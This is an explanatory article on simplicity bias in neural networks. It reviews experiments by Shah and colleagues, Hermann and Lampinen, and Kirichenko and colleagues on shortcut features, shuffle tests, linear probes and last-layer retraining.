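# Simplicity bias in deep networks: why gradient descent prefers simple features and ignores complex ones

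## What is simplicity bias, and how is reliance on a feature measured?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit their training data with simple functions or simple features when more complex ones would fit equally well. Researchers first became interested in it as a possible explanation for why networks with far more weights than training examples still predict well on new data. Later they began to suspect that it also does harm, because a network that relies on a simple pattern can score very well on data like its training data but fail when that pattern no longer holds.

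A common example, also used in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026), is a network that sorts photographs into water birds and land birds. Most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land, so the background and the bird itself are both features, meaning properties of the input that predict the label. The background is the simple feature because a crude rule about colour and texture over a large area can usually identify it. Telling the birds apart by bill, feet and plumage takes a more complicated rule.

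Suppose the bird and the background both match the label in every training photograph. The two features then have the same predictive power (the accuracy attainable from one feature alone), and nothing in the labels favours either. In a new photograph of a duck on a lawn, however, they point to different labels. The bird is the core feature because its link to the label holds in new settings, while the background is a spurious feature because its link holds only in the training data. The background is called a shortcut if a network relies on it because it is easy to use.

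### Loss, logits and residuals

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights arranged in layers. Each layer passes its outputs, called activations, to the next. For a task with two classes, such as "water bird" and "land bird", the last layer can produce a single raw score $z$, called the logit. In this example, a positive logit favours "water bird" and a negative one favours "land bird". The logistic function turns the logit into a probability of "water bird", $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so $z=0$ gives 0.5 and $z=4$ gives about 0.98.

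Training also needs a number for how wrong the network is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. With $y=1$ for a water bird and $y=0$ for a land bird,

$$L = -y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p).$$

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 has a loss of one bit on that label, and a network that gives it 0.98 has a loss of about 0.03 bits.

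Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes how much the loss would change if one nudged each weight, and then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version in general use, does this on a small random batch of examples at a time. For one example and one weight $w$, the chain rule splits the derivative into two factors:

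$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial w}=-(y-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial w}.$$

The first factor comes out so neatly because $dp/dz=p(1-p)$, which cancels the denominators that appear when one differentiates the logarithms. The quantity $y-p$ is the residual, the part of the label that the current prediction does not yet explain. A water bird with logit 0 has a residual of 0.5. Once its logit has reached 4 the residual is 0.018, and the photograph pulls on the weights with nearly thirty times less force. (With more than two classes the network produces one logit per class, and each class has its own residual of the same form.)

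The smallest possible version of the bird network shows why this matters when two features compete. Let $b$ and $o$ stand for background and bird, each $+1$ for the water type and $-1$ for the land type, and let $z=\alpha b+\beta o$. With step size $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes the two weights by

$$\Delta\alpha=\eta\,(y-p)\,b,\qquad \Delta\beta=\eta\,(y-p)\,o.$$

The same residual multiplies both weight updates, whichever feature reduced it. If the background alone has already pushed the probability of the correct label close to 1, the weight on the bird feature receives almost no correction, even if that feature has contributed nothing to the prediction.

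### Three claims under one name

The phrase "simplicity bias" covers at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

The oldest of the three is that networks learn simple functions first. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, with random labels on 20 to 80 per cent of the examples. The networks reached their best accuracy on validation images before they had fitted the training labels, so they picked up the regular patterns before they memorised the noise. The researchers measured the complexity of the learned function by the share of data points that have a differently classified point close by, and this share grew during training.

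Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. They took the information that the network's predictions carry about the label and subtracted the information that those predictions still carry once the linear classifier's predictions are known. The difference is the information that the two share. On one task with photographs, when the network first performed as well as the linear classifier, the shared part was 80 per cent of the network's information about the label. A random classifier that was equally informative about the label accounted for only 31 per cent. The linear part persisted even when training continued until the network fitted every example. Nakkiran and colleagues caution that the network's decision boundary can be very complex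 at this early stage, even though most of its predictions agree with a linear rule.

A stronger claim, extreme simplicity bias, is that the network uses only the simple feature even at the end of training. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reported this for datasets built for the purpose. In the bird example, such a network would answer by the background and give the same answer whatever bird one pasted in front of it. This does not follow from the claim about order, because a network could learn the background first and the bird later. The networks of Arpit and colleagues did move on from simple patterns to complicated ones, because simple patterns left many of the random labels unexplained.

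The remaining claim is that most settings of a network's weights compute simple functions, even without training. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew random weights for a small network with seven binary inputs, counted how often each function appeared, and found that the frequent ones were all simple. The experiment involved no competing features and no gradient descent, so it cannot by itself establish which features a trained bird classifier uses. Whether an initial preference survives training is a separate empirical question. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, found that the initial weights can affect the final network a lot or hardly at all, depending on the training recipe.

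### What counts as simple

All three claims need a measure of simplicity, and the field has not agreed on one. Shah and colleagues complained in 2020 that the notion was vague, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, still describe a broadly applicable measure as elusive. The main candidates are these:

- Number of linear pieces: the fewest straight segments that a decision boundary needs in order to get the best accuracy the feature allows (the measure of Shah and colleagues).
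- Frequency: how rapidly the function's output oscillates as the input changes, which one reads from its decomposition into sine waves.
- Polynomial degree: how high the powers must go in a polynomial that approximates the function.
- Rank: how many independent directions the network's internal representation effectively occupies, a measure that appears in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025).
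- Description length: the number of bits needed to state a rule, plus the bits needed to state the labels once the rule is known (the measure of Marty and colleagues).

These measures of simplicity often agree. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) computed frequency, polynomial degree and compressibility (a practical stand-in for the length of the rule) for networks with random weights and found that the three were closely correlated. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes the same point about functions of binary inputs.

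Measures of simplicity can also disagree badly. For example, parity is the function that returns whether an odd number of $n$ switches are on. Its rule is very short, but written as a polynomial in inputs of $+1$ and $-1$, it is the product of all $n$ inputs, which has the highest possible degree. As that degree suggests, parity is hard to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes it as a standard hard case for gradient-based learning, and *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026), which defines simplicity by degree, refers to the same difficulty for parities over many inputs.

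Zhang and colleagues examined versions of CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text, after further training on a large set of labelled photographs. Under one family of training recipes, models with a higher polynomial degree had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sharpness, a rival measure based on how steeply the loss rises around the final weights, was lower in models with a larger gap.

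The word "frequency" can refer to two different measures. *Neural Redshift* uses it for the frequency of the function that the network computes. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses it for frequency within the image, and measures how strongly the model responds to gradual changes across the picture compared with fine detail. Ripples on water are fine detail in the second sense, but a rule that labels any picture with ripples as a water bird could be very simple in the first.

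A measure of simplicity can also be circular. Marty and colleagues estimate the length of a rule from a network's loss on new examples while it is still learning the rule, so a simple rule is by definition one that the network learns from few examples. This measure may be the right one for predicting what a network will do, but it can't also be independent evidence that networks learn simple rules easily. Counting linear pieces avoids this problem because it doesn't require training a network.

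### Shuffling, swapping and probing

Ordinary test accuracy cannot show which feature a network uses. If the background always matches the type of bird, a network that uses only the background and one that uses only the bird will both classify every image correctly. Experimenters therefore have to separate the features, which they usually do in one of three ways.

The first is to shuffle one feature across examples. One keeps each bird and its label but replaces the background with that of a photograph drawn at random from the whole test set. The new background still looks normal but carries no information about the label. Accuracy on the altered photographs is the randomised accuracy for that feature. In Shah and colleagues' formal version, $S$ is the set of input coordinates that make up the feature, and one replaces their values with an independent draw from their overall distribution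 while the other coordinates and the label stay the same. With two equally common classes, this reduces accuracy to 50 per cent if the network relies only on $S$ and leaves it unchanged if the network ignores $S$.

A swap is a harsher test than a shuffle. It gives every water bird a land background and every land bird a water background, so a network that uses only the background gets every bird wrong. A shuffle gives about half the photographs a background from their own class and the rest a background from the other class. If exchanging backgrounds within a class doesn't lower accuracy, the randomised accuracy is about the average of the ordinary accuracy and the swapped accuracy.

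The linear probe tests whether a layer's activations contain information about the bird. The experimenter freezes the network's weights, records the layer's activations for many photographs, and trains a new linear classifier to predict the type of bird from those activations alone. The photographs must have shuffled backgrounds, so that the background doesn't predict the type of bird. Otherwise the classifier can succeed by using background information in the activations, even if they contain nothing about the bird itself.

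The accuracies below, in per cent, are invented. They show what each test would read for three networks that are indistinguishable on ordinary photographs.

| Test | Network uses only the background | Network uses only the bird | Network uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Background shuffled | 50 | 100 | 80 |
| Bird shuffled (label follows the background) | 100 | 50 | 70 |
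| Background swapped (label follows the bird) | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Linear probe for the background | 100 | 90 | 98 |
| Linear probe for the bird | 85 | 100 | 97 |

In the last column, the model's prediction matches the bird in 60 per cent of the contradictory photographs and the background in the other 40 per cent. The two shuffle results are therefore 80, the average of 100 and 60, and 70, the average of 100 and 40.

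Accuracy alone can miss a weak dependence on a feature. If the background always moves a network's logit by 5 and the bird moves it by 1, a water bird on water has a logit of 6. Replacing the bird with a land bird lowers the logit to 4, so the network still predicts "water bird". Every shuffle and swap result for this network would match the first column of the table, even though the bird affects its output. Shah and colleagues therefore also compare the logits, and call a network invariant to a feature only if shuffling that feature leaves both the accuracy and the distribution of logits essentially unchanged.

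Probe results need to be interpreted separately from shuffle results, because a probe tests whether information can be read from the activations, not whether the network uses it. A shuffle tests use by changing the input and measuring the effect on the network's own output. The last layer computes the logit $z=w\cdot h$, where $h$ is the list of activations and $w$ is the output weights. If changing the type of bird moves $h$ along a direction $u$ for which $w\cdot u=0$, the logit does not change, and a shuffle finds no reliance on the bird. A probe can still recover the type of bird because it has its own weights, which training can align with $u$.

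If the output depends on the bird, the activations must contain information about the bird somewhere, though a linear classifier may not be able to decode it at every layer. But finding that information doesn't show that the output depends on it. The information can even be present without training. Shah and colleagues mention earlier work in which some features could be partly decoded from untrained networks. The 85 in the first column of the table could just as well be 50 or 100 without changing any other number in that column.

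## Do networks really ignore a complex feature when a simple one is enough?

Most of the evidence for extreme simplicity bias comes from datasets that Shah and colleagues built in 2020. In an ordinary photograph, it is hard to separate the features or tell how complex a rule each one requires. The researchers therefore put each feature in its own coordinates or its own half of an image, so that they could shuffle one without changing the others.

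### The datasets

The synthetic datasets use three kinds of coordinate. On a linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a cut at zero separates the classes. A noisy linear coordinate has the same layout for 90 per cent of the examples, but the other 10 per cent fall at random between −0.1 and 0.1 whatever their class. Guessing gets half of those right, so a classifier using only this coordinate can reach 95 per cent accuracy.

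On a slab coordinate, the two classes occupy alternating intervals. A five-slab coordinate has five intervals and needs four cuts to separate the classes, and a seven-slab coordinate needs six. Shah and colleagues measure simplicity by counting these cuts, which they call "linear pieces", so a linear coordinate is simpler than a five-slab one, which is simpler than a seven-slab one. Slab coordinates are also symmetrical about zero. Both classes therefore have the same average on a slab coordinate, and it has no linear correlation with the label even though it determines the label completely.

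A standard dataset has 50 coordinates. The first is the simple feature and the other 49 are slabs. Given the label, the coordinates are independent of each other. The researchers then rotate the whole dataset at random, so no single network input corresponds to a single feature.

In MNIST-CIFAR, the image version, each example is a handwritten digit from MNIST stacked on a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Zeros are always paired with cars and ones with trucks. The digit corresponds to the linear coordinate and the photograph to the slabs. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

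### What the trained networks used

Shah and colleagues trained networks on these data and then shuffled either the simple feature or all the complex ones together. Their main score is the AUC, which in their paper means the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve comes from ranking the test examples by logit and moving a cutoff down the ranking. Precision is the share of examples above the cutoff that are positive, and recall is the share of all positive examples that are above it. The area is 1.0 if every positive example outranks every negative one, and about 0.5 if the ranking is random and the classes are equally common.

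| Simple feature | Complex features | Networks | AUC, simple feature shuffled | AUC, complex features shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear coordinate | 49 five-slab coordinates | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One five-slab coordinate | 49 seven-slab coordinates | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit | Photograph | MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50, DenseNet121 | 0.50–0.54 | 1.00 |

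The last row covers three choices of classes, including digits 1 and 4 in place of 0 and 1, and aeroplanes and ships in place of cars and trucks. In the middle row, even the simple feature is a slab that needs four cuts. The networks learned it and ignored the seven-slab coordinates, so a general preference for linear rules can't fully explain the simplicity bias.

The logits support the same conclusion as the AUC. Shuffling every complex feature left their distribution essentially unchanged, which is evidence against a weak dependence that accuracy alone would miss. A network that ignores the complex features in this way will therefore stay just as confident when all of them contradict the simple one.

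A network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units used only the simple feature even when its training data also contained 249 complex ones.

The networks could learn the complex feature from the data they had, but the presence of the simple one stopped them from using it. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature and trained on the same number of examples, the networks reached 100 per cent accuracy using the slabs. Likewise, GoogLeNet reached 95.4 per cent on photographs of cars and trucks without digits, but it ignored the photographs when a digit was placed above each one.

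The result also held under most changes to how the networks were trained. The researchers tried three optimisers (SGD, plus Adam and RMSProp, which adapt the step size for each weight) and four activation functions, the non-linear functions that the units apply. They added dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. They also multiplied the initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 10. In all these runs, the AUC stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 when the simple feature was shuffled.

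The starting point did matter if it already contained the complex feature. The researchers took one network that had learned seven-slab coordinates and another with random weights, and started training from mixtures of the two. When the slab network made up no more than about half of the mixture, the trained network used only the linear coordinate. When it made up more, the network's dependence on the slabs fell considerably during training but did not vanish. Even when training started from the slab network alone, which already classified almost everything correctly, the network came to use the linear coordinate as well. The researchers suggest this happened because the training loss was not quite zero at the start, so gradient descent could still reduce it.

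### When the simple feature is right only 95 per cent of the time

In the experiments so far, ignoring the complex feature does not reduce accuracy on new data of the same kind. Shah and colleagues therefore replaced the linear coordinate with the noisy one, which allows 95 per cent accuracy, and kept 49 seven-slab coordinates that each allow 100 per cent. They trained six fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units. For each network, they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and chose the combination with the best validation accuracy.

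Test accuracy was between 94.0 and 94.9 per cent, about the level achievable with the noisy coordinate alone. Shuffling that coordinate reduced accuracy to just under 50 per cent, so the slabs contributed nothing to predictions on new examples. Networks of the same sizes reached about 100 per cent accuracy on the slabs when the noisy coordinate was absent.

Training accuracy, however, was between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent, which is too high for the noisy coordinate alone to explain. About 4,000 of the 40,000 training examples fall in the band where that coordinate is uninformative. A network that guessed on those would get about 2,000 wrong, or 5 per cent of the whole set. The reported accuracies correspond to only 40 to 640 errors.

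The networks with one hidden layer could not have fitted these examples through the noisy coordinate alone, even with a very jagged rule. A network with 300 ReLU units (units that pass on positive values and output zero otherwise) can change its predicted label at most 301 times along a single coordinate, but the labels of 4,000 examples in random order change about 2,000 times. These networks must therefore have used the slab coordinates to memorise the ambiguous training examples by their position, which does not help with a new example in the band.

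So the invariance to complex features that Shah and colleagues report holds for new data, but on the memorised examples the output does depend on the slab coordinates. The gap also complicates the idea that networks don't learn complex features because a simple one has already removed all the residuals. Here a tenth of the examples kept large residuals after the network had learned the simple feature, and the network fitted them individually even though any slab rule would have fitted them all.

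With stronger weight decay, training accuracy also stayed at 95 per cent after 10 million updates. So blocking memorisation was not enough to make the networks use the slabs, although strong weight decay may also make the slab rule harder to learn. The main experiment used only one training-set size. Marty and colleagues predict that learners move from simple to complex features as the data grow, so the result might differ with far more examples.

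### Perturbations, ensembles and adversarial training

A network that uses one feature is easy to fool. Suppose a network took a vote over 50 coordinates. An attacker would have to move about 25 of them to overturn the vote, and if each moves by a distance $a$, the total change has length $\sqrt{25}\,a=5a$. A change of length $a$ is enough to fool a network that uses one coordinate, so its margin (here, the distance from an example to the decision boundary) is smaller.

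Shah and colleagues tested this with universal adversarial perturbations, which are small, fixed changes added to every input to make the network fail. On the synthetic data and on MNIST-CIFAR, the most effective perturbations put more than 99 per cent of the permitted change into the simple feature. For DenseNet121, the perturbation changed a few pixels around the digit but not the photograph. The perturbations were nearly the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, which would explain why an attack on one also works on another.

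Ensembles average the predictions of several independently trained networks, which helps if the networks make different mistakes. Networks trained on data with 50 equally simple five-slab coordinates did make different mistakes, because different random starts led to different slabs. Individual networks had about 75 per cent test accuracy on a deliberately small training set, and ensembles of five and ten improved on that by roughly 15 and 20 per cent. Ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75 per cent on data with one noisy linear coordinate that allowed 75 per cent accuracy, because every member relied on that coordinate and failed on the same examples.

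Adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs that an attacker has perturbed, ought to reward the use of more features. Shah and colleagues tested this on a 20-dimensional dataset. Its ten five-slab coordinates had narrow gaps between the classes, and its ten seven-slab coordinates had gaps three times as wide. A classifier that uses only the five-slabs can withstand perturbations up to length 0.30, and one that uses all 20 coordinates can withstand about 0.62. Networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units learned to resist perturbations up to 0.25 using the five-slabs alone. From 0.30 upwards, where the five-slabs no longer suffice, training broke down and accuracy fell to 50 per cent. The experiment produced no network that used the more complex seven-slabs, but because training failed in the range that required them, it is weak evidence about what a successful run would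 have learned.

The MNIST-CIFAR version of this test is weaker evidence. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from nearly zero to between 98 and 99 per cent, and the researchers report that the networks still ignored the photographs. The heading "CIFAR10-Randomized" in their table should almost certainly refer to the digits. The accuracies under it are near 50 per cent, which taken literally would mean that the networks relied on the photographs, but the table gives the same values for ordinarily trained networks, whose AUC elsewhere in the paper stays at 1.00 when the photographs are shuffled. The attack is also a problem because it could change each pixel by 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change that large can remove most of what distinguishes a car from a truck in a small photograph, so training against it would favour the digit.

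### Objections from the reviewers

The NeurIPS reviewers disagreed about how much the experiments by Shah and colleagues prove. One found them very convincing. Another pointed out that one can always construct a dataset on which a given preference fails, so harm on constructed data is no surprise. A third lowered their score after the rebuttal because the claims still seemed too broad. The meta-review recommended publication but required more cautious wording, and called the link to the fragility of networks in general unsupported.

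The datasets were indeed constructed, which is a reason not to infer from these results that simplicity bias does harm in practice. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the preference for simple features is extreme. Nobody could have known in advance that a network with ample capacity and data would make no use of 49 perfectly predictive features, and that finding holds whether or not such data occur in nature.

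Another question in the meta-review was whether the effect needed many complex features, since the experiments used 50 dimensions. The published paper addresses this with a dataset of just two coordinates, one linear and one seven-slab. The AUC was 0.51 when the linear coordinate was shuffled and 1.00 when the slab coordinate was shuffled. A related request concerned the paper's theorem, which proves the preference for simple features for a network with one hidden layer on a stylised dataset, but only when the number of dimensions is extremely large.

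One reviewer asked whether MNIST is necessarily less complex than CIFAR-10. The reply gave the accuracy of linear classifiers on each half of the images, which was 99.9 per cent for the digits and 68.9 per cent for the vehicle photographs. The digits are therefore simpler by one definition, because a linear rule is enough to classify them but not the photographs. But 68.9 per cent is well above chance, so the photographs also contain a linear feature, and the networks ignored that too. Complexity can't be the reason they ignored it. More likely, the digits already predicted the labels so well that even an easy second feature went unused.

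The two halves also differ in more than complexity. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) notes that the MNIST features are more predictive and vary more from image to image. A network might rely on a bold white stroke on black as much for its contrast as for its simplicity. A large difference in scale can't explain the preference in the synthetic datasets, because all their coordinates run from −1 to 1.

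The data are also artificial in that their features are independent. Any zero can sit above any car, whereas fog in a real photograph obscures both the bird and the background. Independence makes shuffling a clean test. It also makes the complex features unusually valuable in the noisy dataset, because every example that the simple feature can't classify still has 49 perfectly predictive slabs. In natural data, an example that is hard for one feature is often hard for the others, so a network would gain less from learning a second one. In this respect, the artificial data, if anything, favour the complex feature.

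The slabs are at a disadvantage because they have no linear correlation with the label. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based training is known to fail on related patterns with many alternations. They kept to five and seven slabs because networks learn those quickly when no other feature is available. Most complex features in photographs are easier for a linear rule to detect, and the vehicles, at 68.9 per cent, are an example.

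Some of this artificiality is hard to avoid. The meta-reviewer asked whether a feature in a natural image is a pixel, a patch or the output of a filter. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes the reliance on semi-synthetic data to the lack of a rigorous general definition.

### Replications and variants

In a 2026 replication, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt MNIST-CIFAR and trained a small vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to each other. The original experiments did not include this architecture. It scored 99.85 per cent on ordinary test images, 48.05 per cent with the digits shuffled and 99.85 per cent with the photographs shuffled. Adding a training penalty on functions of high polynomial degree gave almost identical results. They had expected this, because such a penalty does not encourage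 a network to use the more complex feature. By contrast, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to find networks that do use the photographs.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used a ten-class version in which each image combines an MNIST digit and a CIFAR photograph. Their fully connected ReLU network relied only on the digits, and it did no better than chance (10 per cent) on test images where only the photograph was informative. They then used an outer training loop to design a new activation function, scoring it on validation images where only the photograph predicted the label. Networks with this function relied more on the photographs, but were still less accurate on them than a network trained on unambiguous photographs. With enough further training, they returned to relying mainly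 on the simple features.

This result is compatible with the earlier finding that the choice of activation function makes no difference. The earlier comparison covered four standard functions, while Teney and colleagues searched for one that favours the photographs and had data in which the two tiles disagreed. Their result shows that neglect of the complex feature depends on the network's design, and that when training stops can affect how much neglect is measured.

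Studies disagree more seriously about the effect of the optimiser. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaced the slabs with Gaussian clusters. One cluster of negative examples sits on one side, and two clusters of positive examples sit on the other, above and below the axis. The first coordinate therefore nearly separates the classes, and the second acts as a blurred three-slab. Gradient descent produced a straight boundary that used only the first coordinate, while Adam produced a bent boundary that used both. Shah and colleagues had found no such advantage for Adam.

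The two experiments differ in several ways. In the newer one, the complex feature needs two cuts, compared with up to six in the older one, only two coordinates are informative, and the straight boundary is slightly less accurate than the bent one. Adam can therefore weaken the preference for the simple feature on some data, but it did not do so on the original slab datasets.

*Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) gives a more direct counter-example, using data with one linear and one non-linear feature. When the linear feature lay along an input direction to which the architecture responds strongly, the network used it and did no better than chance on the non-linear one. When the linear feature lay along a direction to which the architecture responds weakly, the network learned the non-linear feature. The number of cuts a feature needs is therefore not always enough to predict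 which feature a network will use.

On MNIST-CIFAR itself, Vasudeva and colleagues also report better results with Adam than with SGD, but they measure accuracy decoded from the network's internal features, not how much its output relies on those features. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* makes the same distinction about the standard shuffle test. Even if the layers that process the image have learned both features, the final classifier will rely mostly on the digits, so a better test would train that classifier on images whose digits have already been shuffled.

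## Is the complex feature missing from the network or only unused?

Shah and colleagues found that shuffling the complex features in their data left the network's logits unchanged. This would happen if the hidden layers never computed those features, or if they computed them but the last layer gave them no weight. Refitting the last layer on a small set of suitable examples could repair the network in the second case but not in the first.

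The complex feature seems to be missing from some networks and only unused in others. It usually remains in the hidden layers if the simple feature is wrong on some training examples, or if the network had already learned the complex feature from other data. If training starts from random weights and the simple feature always matches the label, the complex feature is sometimes no easier to read from the hidden layers than if it had never appeared in the training data.

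### What a linear probe can settle

If the hidden layers compute the complex feature, a linear probe on them should predict it about as accurately as a network trained on that feature alone. If they don't, the probe will do worse, but it may still beat chance, because even layers with random weights preserve some of the information in their input. The right baseline is therefore a probe on an untrained network with the same architecture.

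This baseline can be high. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used images of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. A probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image classifier, could identify either letter more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent for guessing.

Training doesn't remove all the information that is irrelevant to the task, either. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), a network learned to classify small pictures of clothing, each in one of ten colours. A probe could read the colour from the activations even when colour was unrelated to the label. A probe of what the paper calls centroids, which reflect how the network's output responds to changes in its input, could read colour only to the extent that it was relevant to the task.

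### When the two features always agree

Each image in Hermann and Lampinen's main dataset shows one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. For the experiments with redundant features, they paired two of these features perfectly, so that, for example, every triangle was red and every trapezoid orange. A network could then learn the labels from either feature. They trained AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50 on such images, froze the weights, and fitted probes on images in which the features were independent.

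After training, one feature of each pair was always much easier to read than the other. In both architectures, colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The order was the same in the untrained networks, where a probe could read colour perfectly, shape less well and texture worst. Readability before training therefore predicted which feature would be easier to read afterwards, but with only three features this is weak evidence that one caused the other.

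Training sometimes made the losing feature harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network. This happened to shape in two of AlexNet's upper layers when the other feature was colour, and to texture in one layer when the other feature was shape. The networks therefore lost information about a feature that predicted every label, though in many cases a probe could still decode part of it.

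In a second experiment, the researchers trained a five-layer network on 256 strings of 32 bits. A linear classifier could extract the easy feature, while the hard one was an XOR, which is true when exactly one of two particular bits is on. The hard feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did between 50 and 100 per cent. The network preferred the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80 per cent of the time.

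Here the complex feature seems to be missing. A probe could read the XOR reliably from the last hidden layer only when the network's output also relied on it. Probes with a hidden layer and four times as many examples did little better, so the problem wasn't just that the first probe was linear. Probes could still read individual input bits with about 80 per cent accuracy, so the network had kept some information about the XOR's inputs without computing the XOR. That information was too degraded to help much. If the errors on two such bits are independent, combining them gives the right XOR only $0.8^2+0.2^2=68$ per cent of the time.

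In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) probed networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR and two easier variants. The top half of each image was a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half, which defined the label, was a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the dataset. They trained a ResNet-20 from random weights, then fitted a probe on images in which the two halves were independent. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of top and bottom that the classifier handles worst.

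When the top digit always matched the label in training, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0 per cent. But a probe on the same network separated 7s from 9s with 99 per cent accuracy and also classified the clothes well. Kirichenko and colleagues take this as evidence that networks represent the complex feature even under perfect correlation.

Their control experiment suggests a narrower conclusion. They trained another network on the top digits alone and probed it for the bottom halves, which it had never seen. The probe reached 92.5 per cent on 7s and 9s, 92.1 per cent on clothes and 61.4 per cent on vehicles. Training on both halves clearly beat this control for the 7s and 9s, but the results were comparable for clothes and vehicles. A network that had seen a car or truck in every training image therefore held about as much readable information about vehicles as one that had seen none.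 In Shah and colleagues' reply to their reviewers, a linear classifier reached 68.9 per cent even on the raw vehicle pixels, although that figure isn't a worst-group accuracy.

On the original version of the problem, the complex feature therefore looks largely missing from the network. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports a result that fits this. Probes recovered more information about the photographs from the networks' middle layers when a modified training method had pushed the networks to learn additional features.

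### Retraining only the last layer

The result changed when a few training images had a top digit that didn't match the label. With 99 or 95 per cent of the images matching, the probe came close to the accuracy of a network trained without the digits, including on vehicles. The digit predicts the wrong label for the mismatched images, so their residuals stay large until the network uses another feature to classify them.

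However, networks don't always learn the complex feature when the simple one is imperfectly correlated with the label. Shah and colleagues' noisy coordinate was also limited to 95 per cent accuracy, but their networks memorised the ambiguous examples without learning a slab rule that worked on new ones. Seven-slab coordinates may be harder to learn than vehicles, and the ambiguous examples in Shah's data gave no consistent evidence against the simple feature.

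Kirichenko and colleagues turned the probe into a repair method, which they call Deep Feature Reweighting:

1. Train the network in the usual way on the full dataset.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on held-out examples in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights encourages the new layer to drop features it doesn't need.
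4. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

They tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the 4,795 training images, leaving 240 mismatched. They also used CelebA, a dataset of face photographs labelled by whether the hair is blond, with gender as the spurious feature. Blond men make up 1 per cent of the images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs on which a network can train before training on either dataset.

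| How the hidden layers were trained | Waterbirds, original last layer | Waterbirds, new last layer | CelebA, original last layer | CelebA, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 74.9 | 92.9 | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| The dataset only | 6.9 | 53.9 | 39.8 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7 | – | 73.1 |

The gains in the first row are large, but mean accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent. The balanced images alone could not have taught the network about birds. When the researchers used them to retrain every layer from scratch, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.6 per cent.

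The other two rows show that this result depends heavily on pretraining. With hidden layers that had never trained on Waterbirds, a new last layer already reached 88.7 per cent, and training on the dataset added only about four points. Without ImageNet pretraining, the new last layer did little better than guessing on the worst group. So the Waterbirds result mostly shows that training with a misleading background did not erase the bird features the network had already learned. It is weaker evidence on whether such training can create those features. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the poor result without ImageNet to the small dataset, which is plausible, since fewer than 5,000 images may be too few to learn bird features even with balanced backgrounds.

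CelebA is better evidence that ordinary training can produce the core feature in the hidden layers despite a spurious correlation, because the new last layer reached 85.0 per cent without any pretraining. But hair colour is hardly a more complex feature than gender, so the result doesn't show what happens when the core feature is much harder to learn than the spurious one.

The Waterbirds networks used the bird as well as the background. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network from ImageNet weights on data with every mismatched image removed. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent on ordinary test images but 94 per cent on birds against plain grey, close to the 95.5 per cent of a network trained on grey backgrounds. In a network trained on the usual Waterbirds data, they also found that the logit for a whole image was roughly the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background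 alone. The last layer was using the bird, but the background contributed more to the logit when the two favoured different classes. In Shah and colleagues' networks, by contrast, the complex feature had no visible effect on the logits.

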